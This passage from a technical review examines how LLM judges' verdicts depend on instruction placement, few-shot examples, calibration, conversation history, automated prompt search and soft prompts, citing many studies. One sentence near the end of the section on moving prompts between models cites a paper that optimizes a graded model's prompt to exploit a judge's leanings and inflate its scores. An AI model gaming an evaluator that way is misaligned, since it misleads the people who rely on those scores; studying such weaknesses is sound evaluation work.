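No published study appears to have tested the same grading instructions in both the system prompt and the user message. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay and used a program to count how many they followed. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The same change lowered compliance by 8.7 points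 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

*Style Amnesia* (2025) reports a more one-sided result for models that speak. Several followed an instruction to sound sad less often when it was in the system message, with drops of about 20% to 50%. If judges vary in the same way, finding the better position requires trying both with the model in question.

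The number of rules affected Eliav's models much more than the rules' position did. With 10 rules, the five models followed every rule in 59–94% of essays. This fell to 9–31% with 40 rules and at most 2% with 80. Applying criteria is a different task from writing under constraints, but a judge given dozens of rules in one prompt may well overlook some too.

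## Examples placed in the prompt

A few-shot example in a judge's prompt usually contains a question, an answer and the verdict a person gave, sometimes with a short reason. The examples change the probabilities of the judge's verdict tokens but not the model's weights, so deleting them from the prompt restores the original judge.

Examples can show how to apply the criteria. Under the previous section's instruction for grading help-desk answers, an answer gets a 3 when the article supports every factual statement. The instruction doesn't specify whether "about a week" counts as supported when the article gives a refund time of 5 to 7 business days. An example that gives this answer a 3 shows that it does, and the judge can treat similar paraphrases the same way.

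Examples can also show the judge what each grade on a scale means. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) includes a prompt for grading search results from 0 to 3. The prompt defines the grades, then shows passages that human assessors graded for three other queries, with one passage for each grade. The judge can then compare a new passage with one that was graded 1 and one that was graded 2.

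Examples also suggest, intentionally or not, how common each verdict is. Including one passage per grade suggests the four grades are equally common, but the assessors had given 64% of past passages a 0 and only 6% a 3. The prompt also lists these percentages, which may counteract that impression.

### Verdict balance as a term in the logit

For a judge that answers "yes" (accept) or "no" (reject), the effect of verdict balance has a simple form. The judge accepts an answer when the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no", so only the margin between them matters:

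margin = evidence from this answer + b

Here b is the constant amount that the examples' verdicts add to the "yes" logit for every answer. The probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)). If b = 1, a 40% chance of "yes" rises to 64%, and a 5% chance rises to 13%. Only the first verdict flips, so the change mostly affects borderline answers. Adding b is equivalent to lowering the threshold by the same amount, and it doesn't change how the answers rank. Examples that clarify the criteria change the evidence term by different amounts for different answers, and only that kind of change can improve how well the grader separates good answers from bad ones.

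Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found such a shift in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version four film reviews labelled positive or negative and had it classify others. When one label was more common among the examples, the model chose it far more often, although the test reviews were evenly split. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

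Much of the resulting error came from a misplaced threshold. With one prompt, the model gave high "positive" probabilities to both positive and negative reviews, so the usual threshold of 50% produced many false positives. A threshold of 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without any labelled data. The user keeps the instructions and examples but replaces the test item with something empty of content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label the same probability. With one pair of examples, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The program then divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for the empty input:

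corrected p(label) ∝ p(label) / p(label for "N/A")

For a review with a 60% probability of "positive", this gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the verdict changes to negative. A review with a 70% probability stays positive, at 59% after rescaling. This is the same as subtracting log(0.618 / 0.382) = 0.48 from the margin. The program uses that number as its estimate of b together with any preference for one label that the model had before it saw the examples.

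Zhao and colleagues calibrated GPT-3 using its average probabilities for three empty inputs. With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest model's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% on sorting news by topic, but only from 93.6% to 94.3% on film reviews, where there was little to correct.

The method needs access to token probabilities, and an empty input may not be neutral for a judge. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes this problem in a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two texts are identical and the model leans toward finding a match. A judge that compares an answer with a reference could do the same. Its high probability of "yes" would then be reasonable, because the texts match, and correcting for it would make the judge too strict.

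### Fixed answers graded with different examples

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the balance of verdicts among the examples in a prompt affects a judge. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B with frozen weights, read a question about a video, the correct answer and a video model's answer, then decided whether the model's answer was acceptable. The questions came from the benchmarks NExT-QA, where correct answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, where most are single words.

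Ahmad and colleagues compared four sets of examples in the judge's prompt, each containing four examples with verdicts. One set had one "yes" and three "no" verdicts, two sets had two of each, and one had three "yes" and one "no". They checked 200 generated answers per benchmark and used the same answers with every set, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge. Two people labelled each answer without seeing the judge's verdict. They agreed on 85% and 86% of the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest.

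When one or two of the four examples had a "yes" verdict, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate on both benchmarks. When three did, the judge's rate exceeded the human rate by 29.5 points on NExT-QA and 19.5 points on MSVD-QA.

People accepted 113 of the 200 NExT-QA answers (the good ones) and rejected 87 (the bad ones). The judge's error counts give the two acceptance rates from the first section. With the balanced set S4, the judge rejected 42 good answers, so it accepted 71 of 113 (0.63), and it accepted 40 of the 87 bad ones (0.46). With the "yes"-heavy set S3, it accepted 106 good answers (0.94) and 66 bad ones (0.76).

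| Example set | "Yes" verdicts | False accepts | False rejects | True acceptance | False acceptance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 1 of 4 | 33 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| S4 | 2 of 4 | 40 | 42 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| S5 | 2 of 4 | 33 | 36 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| S3 | 3 of 4 | 66 | 7 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 | −1.12 |

The gap between the two rates is 0.17 with S4 and 0.18 with S3. With S3, the judge accepted far more answers, both good and bad, but was hardly any better at telling them apart, which suggests that S3 lowered its threshold for saying "yes". The last two columns support this reading, since S3's d′ is within the range of the other sets but its c is far lower than any of theirs. On MSVD-QA, the same calculation gives S3 a d′ of 0.71, against 0.56 to 0.95 for the others.

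S2 and S5 separate good answers from bad better than S4 does. The content of the examples might explain this, but verdict balance cannot, since S4 and S5 have the same balance. The difference may also be due to chance, because with so few answers each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2.

The "no"-heavy set did not lower acceptance as much as the "yes"-heavy set raised it, as it would have if each "yes" verdict contributed a fixed term. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward accepting, so "yes" examples reinforce a tendency that "no" examples must first overcome. Their figures give this little support, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases. They did not record the logits, which would have allowed a direct test of the explanation.

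The evidence for the asymmetry is also thin, because only one set of four examples represented each skewed ratio. S3 had a different mix of question types too, with one question about causes and two about timing, while the other sets had two about causes and one about timing. Ahmad and colleagues think this is unlikely to have caused such a large jump, since scores for different question types differed by only about 9 points. The order of the verdicts is another possible cause. The researchers kept the order within each set fixed, but the sets may have ended on different verdicts, and the last example had a strong effect on GPT-3. Larger judges, numerical scores and pairwise grading remain untested.

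A poor set of examples can still inflate scores substantially. On the full NExT-QA test set, the video model's measured accuracy was 82.2% with S3 and averaged 55.4% with the other three sets. Users can easily create a set like S3 by accident, because people often pick good answers as examples. Balancing the verdicts avoids the inflated score but doesn't make the judge reliable. Kappa between the judge and people was only 0.17 to 0.36 across the tested conditions, compared with 0.69 between the two people on NExT-QA.

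### Choosing and ordering examples

Results depend on which examples are used, as well as on their verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues drew five single examples at random and measured the share of NExT-QA answers that the judge accepted with each. The share ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%, a spread of 18 points, compared with 55.1% without an example. The average gain over the five draws was 5.9 points, which was not statistically significant, but someone who tried only the best draw would have reported a gain of 16 points. Part of the spread came from the video model, which was given the same examples and adapted the form of its answers to them. With four examples, the spread was 4.2 points, excluding the "yes"-heavy set.

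A more deliberate method picks examples that cover the range of cases. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge to score short stories on several qualities. It set aside 20% of 97 human-rated stories as possible examples, grouped them by their pattern of scores and picked representative stories from the groups. It kept the other 80% for checking the judge. This separation matters because a judge can look accurate on an answer whose grade is already in its prompt.

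Another method adds to the prompt the cases that the judge gets most wrong. The 2024 survey by Li and colleagues describes ALLURE, which does this repeatedly. These examples target the judge's weaknesses, but they can also upset the balance between "yes" and "no" verdicts in the prompt. If a judge is too lenient, its worst mistakes are bad answers that it accepted, so nearly all the new examples will be labeled "no".

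Retrieval chooses different examples for each answer. A program compares the new answer with a store of graded ones, by shared words or vector similarity, and puts the closest matches in the prompt. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) compared retrieval with choosing the examples that human annotators disagreed on most. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for six annotators is 1 bit when they split three to three and 0.65 bits when they split five to one. They also tested a third method, which retrieved similar texts and kept the most disputed ones.

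Muscato and colleagues had four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters label hate speech and offensive or abusive language. The choice of examples noticeably affected the results, but prompts with examples often failed to reproduce the spread of human opinion. Because a single majority label does not show that spread, they also tried examples that listed every annotator's label or the share of annotators who chose each label.

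For judging search results, the most useful examples may be other results for the same query. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports that McKechnie and colleagues tested seven ways of selecting examples on one small Llama model and recommended using many from the same query. These examples show the judge what counts as relevant to that query, which general criteria cannot specify. However, people must grade some results for every query, and *LLMs as Assessors* rejects the method as impractical for large collections.

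With retrieval, the mix of "yes" and "no" examples also varies from answer to answer. If one answer's nearest neighbours are mostly "yes" cases and another's are mostly "no", the judge may apply a different threshold to each. This can help when similar answers deserve similar verdicts, but it does harm when a bad answer closely resembles good ones, for example because only a date is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tried every possible order of four examples in the prompt and found that GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews ranged from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. Muscato and colleagues found that order had limited impact, but they used newer models and compared random order only with an order that started with the cases annotators agreed on. Two ways of ordering examples can perform about equally well on average even when individual orders differ greatly, so a user with a fixed set of examples should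 try several orders.

### More examples and more consistent grades

In the first test of examples for a chatbot judge, the examples improved consistency but not agreement with people. In their 2023 study of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues gave judges three example comparisons with verdicts written by GPT-4. Answer A was better in one, B was better in another and the third was a tie. They then tested whether each judge kept its verdict when two very similar answers swapped places.

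| Judge | Examples | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Three | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Three | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude v1 | None | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude v1 | Three | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |

When Zheng and colleagues added examples to the prompt, all three judges became more consistent, but GPT-3.5 switched from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as before, and the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive. The team kept the prompt without examples for its main experiments.

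Longer context windows later made it possible to include hundreds of examples. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate Llama 3 70B's answers to 200 school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The examples contained ratings and explanations that GPT-4o had produced earlier without examples. With more examples, two rounds of grading matched more often, though this improvement stopped by 256 examples. Adding questions and answers without ratings made almost no difference to consistency, so the gain seems to come from the ratings and explanations.

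Song and colleagues also report better quality with more examples, but they measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred the new evaluations to those it had written without examples. They did not compare the ratings with human ratings. They argue that consistent ratings are enough for a judge to be useful, but a judge can be consistently wrong, and GPT-4o's own earlier ratings contain no information about where it differs from people. The study therefore shows that many examples can make a judge use the scale more consistently, but not whether they make it more accurate.

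Later studies of many-shot prompting have mostly looked at other tasks. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) questions the usual practice of picking a large set of examples at random and reusing it for every query. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested models on classifying rows of data tables. Going from 8 to 512 examples raised accuracy by about 4.7 points for GPT-5 mini and about 1.8 points for o3-mini, though o3-mini did worse with 512 examples than with 64. A model with extra training for this kind of task gained more than 15 points, so using many examples well may depend partly on training.

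There is no clear rule for smaller numbers of examples either. One example can be worse than none, because the model may repeat its label. GPT-3's accuracy on a task with 14 topics fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, then rose to 61.0% with four. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples given to current judges and found that more can help, but the results are mixed and depend on the dataset.

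### Earlier judgments in the same conversation

A judge can also receive examples unintentionally. Some users grade many items in one conversation to save money, so the judge sees its earlier verdicts before each new item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects", tested whether this history changes later verdicts. Twelve models decided whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 items alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges, in which the verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

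Each condition ran ten times. In 15.3% of the comparisons, the most common verdict after a history differed from the most common verdict without one. The rate was 29.3% for code, where human raters also agreed least, and 6.4% for meals. The standardized effect was 0.36 when the model's verdicts without a history were close to evenly split, and 0.15 when they were unanimous. This fits the logit account, in which an added term flips borderline cases first.

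The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit concludes that histories push judges toward "no", and that mostly negative ones do so most strongly. But the paper's formula gives a positive value when judges move toward "no" after a mostly negative history, or toward "yes" after a mostly positive one. The reported averages are −0.113 after mostly negative histories and +0.053 after mostly positive ones. By this formula, "yes" became more common in both cases. In a follow-up on code review, the probability of "yes" also rose after both kinds of history, from a starting value of 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B.

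The size of the overall effect is also uncertain, because Temkit could not extract a verdict from 7% of replies. Under the least favourable assumption about those replies, the standardized effect over all items falls from 0.17 to about 0.03.

Five earlier exchanges had about as much effect as fifty in the main experiment, although Llama's probabilities moved further between 5 and 50 in the follow-up. Keeping a conversation fairly short therefore does not solve the problem. An even mix of earlier verdicts doesn't solve it either, since the balanced history produced an average score of −0.101, almost the same as the mostly negative one. Temkit mainly recommends starting a new conversation for every item. This also makes grades easier to reproduce, because the verdict on one answer no longer depends on which answers came before it.

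### When examples help

Examples help most when the user's criteria differ from what the model would assume. A company may accept answers that omit a standard warning, or reject polite answers that promise a refund. A few graded cases can show such a rule more precisely than another paragraph of instructions. If the judge already understands the task, examples add cost and may shift a threshold that was already correct. In tests by Omar and colleagues across 20 datasets, judges qualified to replace a human annotator slightly less often with examples in the prompt than without them (35.3% against 37.3%).

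Borderline cases are also good examples to include, though the balance of verdicts affects them most. Presenting them in pairs can limit this effect. Each pair contains two similar answers with opposite verdicts and a short reason for each. For instance, "about a week" could pass and "within a week" could fail, since 7 business days can take longer than a week. The pair shows where the boundary lies and adds one pass and one fail to the prompt.

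When judges bunch their scores together or use a scale differently from people, an example at each level gives them a reference for comparing new outputs. The clearest examples should be for the levels that people confuse most. Including the same number of examples for each level will still misrepresent how common each score is, so it may help to state the real distribution, as the search-result prompt does.

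Users should compare any prompt that contains examples with one that doesn't, using human-labelled answers that appear in neither prompt. Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the average and spread over at least four draws. If the two acceptance rates show that the examples only moved the threshold, fitting a map from the judge's scores to human scores may correct this more directly than searching for other examples.

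## Automatic search for a better judge prompt

Prompt search automates the trial and error described in the last two sections. A program tries many versions of a judge's prompt, compares the resulting verdicts with human ones, and keeps the version whose verdicts match most closely. People can still read and edit the resulting prompt.

Suppose the company with the help-desk chatbot has 300 answers that its reviewers have graded. A search could run like this:

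1. The company splits the graded answers into three groups of 100: one for finding errors, one for choosing between prompts, and one for a final test.
2. The judge grades a small batch from the error-finding group with the current prompt.
3. Another language model, often a stronger one, reads the cases where the judge and the reviewers disagree and rewrites the prompt. If the judge accepted "within a week" when the article gives 5 to 7 business days, the new version might add that a promised deadline must not be earlier than the article's.
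4. The judge grades the selection group with the new prompt, and the program records how often it agrees with the reviewers.
5. The program picks a prompt to revise next and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
6. The company takes the prompt with the best selection score and tests it once on the last group.

Reviewers' written reasons help in step 3, because a grade alone doesn't show which rule the judge missed. Even so, most rewrites don't improve the prompt. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, beat the version they revised.

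### How GEPA chooses which prompt to revise

If the program always revises the prompt with the highest score, it can spend its whole budget on small changes to one idea. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, proposed a search that also revises prompts with lower averages, provided they succeed where others fail. (The name is short for Genetic-Pareto.)

GEPA first tests each rewrite on the same small batch that exposed the errors. If the score doesn't rise there, GEPA drops the rewrite and saves the cost of a full run. Otherwise it scores the rewrite on every selection item. With three prompts and five items, the results might look like this, where 1 means that the judge matched the human verdict:

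| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Prompt C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |

GEPA will not revise prompt B, because A does at least as well on every item. It picks the next prompt to revise at random from the others, with probability proportional to the number of items on which each has the top score. A has the top score on four items and C on two, so C has a one-in-three chance of being picked despite its low average. A revision of C might keep its success on item 5 and do better on the rest. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average, which here is A.

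In tests on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised scores by 12.4 points on average. Always revising the best prompt raised them by 6.1 points, and keeping a pool of the top four raised them by 5.1. None of the tasks involved judging. A drawback for judge prompts is that the rule also keeps as a candidate any prompt that is the only one to match a mistaken human label.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) traces one short GEPA run on mathematics problems. The starting prompt scored 0.859, its first revision scored 0.868, and a revision of that one scored 0.919. The next two rewrites failed on their small batches of problems. The last rewrite scored 0.912, and GEPA kept it available for further revision because it did better on some problems.

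### Searching over instructions and examples together

An instruction that works well alone may work badly with a particular set of examples, so some methods search for both at once. MIPROv2, a common one, prepares candidate instructions and example sets, then tries combinations of them. It chooses the combinations by Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model uses the results so far to predict which untried combination is likely to score well.

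*HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) searches over eight parts of a judge's prompt, including the scale, the criteria, the number of examples and the order of the components. These parts allow 12,960 combinations, and the search tried at most 71 for each quality being graded. It changes one part of a good combination at a time, favouring values that have worked well, and sometimes jumps to the untried combination that looks best overall.

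Wen and colleagues searched on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. Across four kinds of text and two judges, the rank correlation with human scores was on average 29.4% higher than with the MT-Bench prompt. This gain reflects better ranking, since rank correlation ignores shifts of the whole scale. The gain is smaller against a stronger baseline. For GPT-4o mini grading news summaries, the correlation was 0.432 with the MT-Bench prompt and 0.564 after the search, but a hand-written prompt with examples reached 0.532 when its scores were averaged over 20 calls.

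### What search gains on company data and chatbot comparisons

In *INSTAJUDGE*, Jang and Silavong (2025) tested prompt search at J.P. Morgan Chase. Their four datasets contain 1,250, 120, 111 and 100 human-graded outputs from the bank's topic-labelling and question-answering tools. GPT-4o was the judge, and the baseline was the same instruction without search or examples. They used five-fold cross-validation, which tests each prompt on items the search did not use. Their software usually needs 20 to 50 labelled items.

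Their own method selects examples and leaves the instruction unchanged. It draws ten sets of eight human-graded examples, each with about the same mix of grades as the training data, and keeps the set on which the judge makes the most errors. The judge's agreement with people rose by an average of 56% with these examples, 27% with rewritten instructions, and 64% with both.

The 64% overstates the typical gain because it is an average of relative gains across 22 comparisons, two of which started from correlations of only 0.045 and 0.093. Without those two, the average is 34%. The mean agreement score rose from 0.39 to 0.52 with one software framework and from 0.33 to 0.46 with the other. Search brought almost no improvement when the judge assessed retrieved documents, a task with inputs averaging 6,100 tokens.

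On other tasks, Agrawal and colleagues found that rewriting instructions was enough. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points without adding examples, compared with 5.6 for MIPROv2 with examples. Jang and Silavong did not test GEPA, so the two results don't directly conflict. In a direct comparison described later, GEPA did not help open-weight judges.

The largest search also varied the judge model. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) built 4,480 configurations from 80 prompts, seven open models, four temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks tokens) and a choice between grading pairs in one order or both. They tested all the configurations on 400 human-labelled chatbot comparisons, then the best 1,200 configurations on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 on 3,548.

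On 3,000 new comparisons, the best large judge found by the search agreed with people 49% of the time. The judge from Arena-Hard, an existing benchmark, agreed 50% of the time but cost two and a half times as much. Always choosing the longer answer gave 42% agreement, and random guessing gave 33%. The search may not have improved agreement over an ordinary prompt. Its best judges in the three size classes scored 45%, 47% and 49%. Earlier in the same study, Qwen2.5 models of similar sizes had scored 45%, 48% and 50% with a default prompt, on 6,500 comparisons from the same dataset. The search was still useful for ruling out bad settings, since agreement varied widely between prompts for the same model.

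### Selection by luck

When a search picks the prompt with the highest score, that score usually overstates the prompt's true accuracy. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the program scores each on 100 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average about 1.8 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winning prompt would score about 87%.

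In practice the errors are not independent, because every prompt is scored on the same 100 items. An unusually easy set raises all the scores together and does not help one prompt beat another. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the part that differs between prompts has a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − 0.75) = 2 points, and the winner's advantage shrinks to about 3.6 points. More labels also help, but *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the bias falls only with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

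Hu and Tang measured the effect with GEPA by scoring its prompts on 600 items that the search never used. With 16 selection items, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on sorting questions by type, but the real gain was 19.2. On sorting bank customers' messages, the reported gain was 18.8 and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 selection items, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The gap was larger when GEPA started from a prompt that was already good. With 16 items, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

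A separate test set corrects this bias because luck on the selection items does not carry over to new ones. In the example with 20 equal prompts, the winner's expected score on 100 new items is 80%. But the test set does not remove random error, and the winner may still be a poor choice. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by 5.7 points.

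The number of test items needed depends on how often the two prompts differ. If exactly one of them is right on a share q of the n test items, the standard error of a small gain is about √(q / n). When q is 10%, that is 3.2 points with 100 items and 1.6 with 400, so confirming a gain of 3 points takes roughly 400 labels. A team that chooses another prompt after seeing the test score has used its test set for selection, and needs new labels for an unbiased result.

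### When the target moves

Prompt search treats human labels as fixed, but people often change their criteria while grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine people use a tool that builds automatic checks from criteria and human grades. Most participants were checking a model that extracted names of people, organizations and other entities from tweets.

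Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because the output seemed bad.

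If half of the labels follow "all" and half follow "most", no single prompt can match every label. A random split doesn't reveal the problem, because the test set contains the same mixture. The study is small, but applying its lesson takes little effort. Reviewers can grade a first batch, settle the criteria, and regrade that batch before the search begins.

The answers that a judge sees can change too. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The judge graded streams of 500 chatbot turns, and a search could revise its prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The judge graded each turn before the search could use its label, so every error was measured on an unseen turn. The baseline kept the starting prompt throughout.

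In some streams, low human scores came first and the mix changed abruptly after turn 214. The table gives the average error in points, with the change from the baseline in brackets.

| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after | End of stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rewritten rubric | 0.37 (−58%) | 0.66 (+12%) | 0.52 (−25%) |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA followed by example search | 0.41 (−51%) | 0.49 (−21%) | 0.51 (−27%) |
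| Gemma 4, SIMBA (adds rules and examples) | 0.35 (−59%) | 0.58 (−31%) | 0.47 (−51%) |

Over the whole stream, the GEPA combination had 33% less error than the baseline and SIMBA had 44% less. The rewritten rubric's collapse suggests it had partly fitted the most common human scores. Giving low scores when most human scores are low reduces the average error only until the mix of scores changes.

The baseline was also weak. Kleinkop and colleagues generated it from a description that mentions only bias, while the human score appears to average all three qualities. Some of the gain probably came from telling the judge more accurately what to grade.

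They also tried starting a search whenever the average error on the last 20 labels reached 0.4 points. This reduced the rewritten rubric's error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 but required more searches. The experiment also assumed that a correct human label arrived right after every verdict, which rarely happens in practice.

### Moving a prompt to another model

An optimized prompt may keep some of its advantage when used with a different model. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini, which gained 9.0 points across six tasks. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 12.2 points with prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

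In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They optimized prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 for science questions and algebra proofs, then tried them on three other models. In three of the six cases, a hand-written prompt did better than the optimized one. But the percentages match tests of 36 questions, and each loss amounts to a single question, so these results are weak evidence that the prompts failed to transfer.

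Salinas and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a judge prompt that works well with one model also works well with another. They measured how well each of their 80 prompts worked with each model and correlated the results between models. The correlation was 0.94 between Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but 0.65 between Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5 7B. Similar size therefore seems to matter more than a shared developer, perhaps because small models struggle with complicated output formats.

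Individual settings and search methods transfer less reliably. Wen and colleagues found that including ten examples tended to help GPT-4o mini and hurt Qwen2.5 14B, though the effect varied greatly between tasks. Kleinkop and colleagues compared 23 search set-ups and found only two that balanced cost and error efficiently for both of their judges.

A team that changes its judge model can reuse its human labels even if the old prompt no longer works. It can test the old prompt and a plain one with the new model on the selection labels, and run another search only if neither is good enough. The same kind of search can optimize the prompt of the model being graded. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) does this to raise the scores that judges give the model's legal answers.

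## Learned prompt vectors and score corrections for an unchanged model

Prompt search can only try different words. The model converts each token into a vector, but almost all possible vectors correspond to no token. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that need not correspond to tokens. Training adjusts these vectors until the judge's scores match human ones, while the model's weights stay fixed. Other methods also leave the weights fixed but work with what the judge has already computed. They relabel its scores, use its internal activations, or correct the average it reports.

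### How to train a soft prompt

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained soft prompts for judges as follows:

1. The program splits the judge's ordinary prompt into n tokens and looks up their vectors, e₁ to eₙ.
2. It puts m trainable vectors in front, so the model receives (p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ). The model's layers process the new vectors like any other context.
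3. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program compares these with the human score.
4. The program works out how a small change to each number in the m vectors would affect the loss, and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the training set, three times in this study.

The loss is the cross-entropy on the human score:

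L(P) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here P is the set of trainable vectors, x is the text, and y is the target: the rounded average human score followed by a token that ends the reply. If people gave an answer a 4 and the judge puts 20% on "4", the score adds −ln 0.20 = 1.61 to the loss, compared with 0.36 if the judge puts 70% on it. Only the probability of the right score counts, so a judge that puts the rest of its probability on 3 gets the same penalty as one that puts it on 1.

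In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so 32 vectors make 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's size. A team can keep one small file per criterion and load whichever it needs. But people can't read the vectors or edit them by hand. Janusko and colleagues did not test whether a soft prompt still works when the model changes.

### Results on shopping conversations

Janusko and colleagues used English conversations from FairBotBench, the shopping benchmark on which Kleinkop and colleagues tested prompt search. Three people had rated each chatbot turn for bias, toxicity and personalization, with 5 as the best score for each. Janusko and colleagues trained on 9,615 turns and tested on 1,941. Their judges were Qwen 3.5 0.8B and 9B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each combination of model and quality had its own soft prompt of 32 vectors, and the text after it still contained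 a short written rubric.

The soft prompt raised agreement with people in all 12 combinations and reduced the average error from a range of 0.89 to 2.64 points with the rubric alone to a range of 0.35 to 0.82. For the smallest Qwen model, alpha rose from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities, though the GPT models had only the short rubric and no training on the human scores.

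These gains look larger than they are because the short rubric worked so badly. With it, the Qwen judges gave mostly 1s and 2s for toxicity, while people gave mostly 4s and 5s. Giving the judges the longer guideline written for the human annotators fixed much of this without any training. On toxicity, it raised Qwen 3.5 9B's alpha from −0.398 to 0.757 and Llama 3.1 8B's from −0.539 to 0.644. Llama's alpha with a soft prompt averaged 0.752 over three training runs, so the guideline alone achieved 92% of the soft prompt's improvement. Soft prompts still did better than the guideline, and they were more dependable on bias and personalization, where the guideline helped some models and hurt others.

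Several further tests help to explain where the improvement comes from.

**Untrained vectors.** Putting 32 random vectors in front of the rubric also raised agreement sometimes, but results varied widely between random sets. Apparently, just disturbing the input can stop a judge from giving nearly everything the same score. Trained vectors did better in every case except Llama 3.2 1B on bias when training started from random vectors.

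The researchers also trained vectors without any written instructions. For Qwen 3.5 9B, agreement was 0.03 to 0.08 higher than with the rubric. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was lower on all three qualities, falling from 0.752 to 0.583 on toxicity. Without a rubric, the program chose the most probable of the five digits instead of letting the model write freely, which could account for Qwen's small gain.

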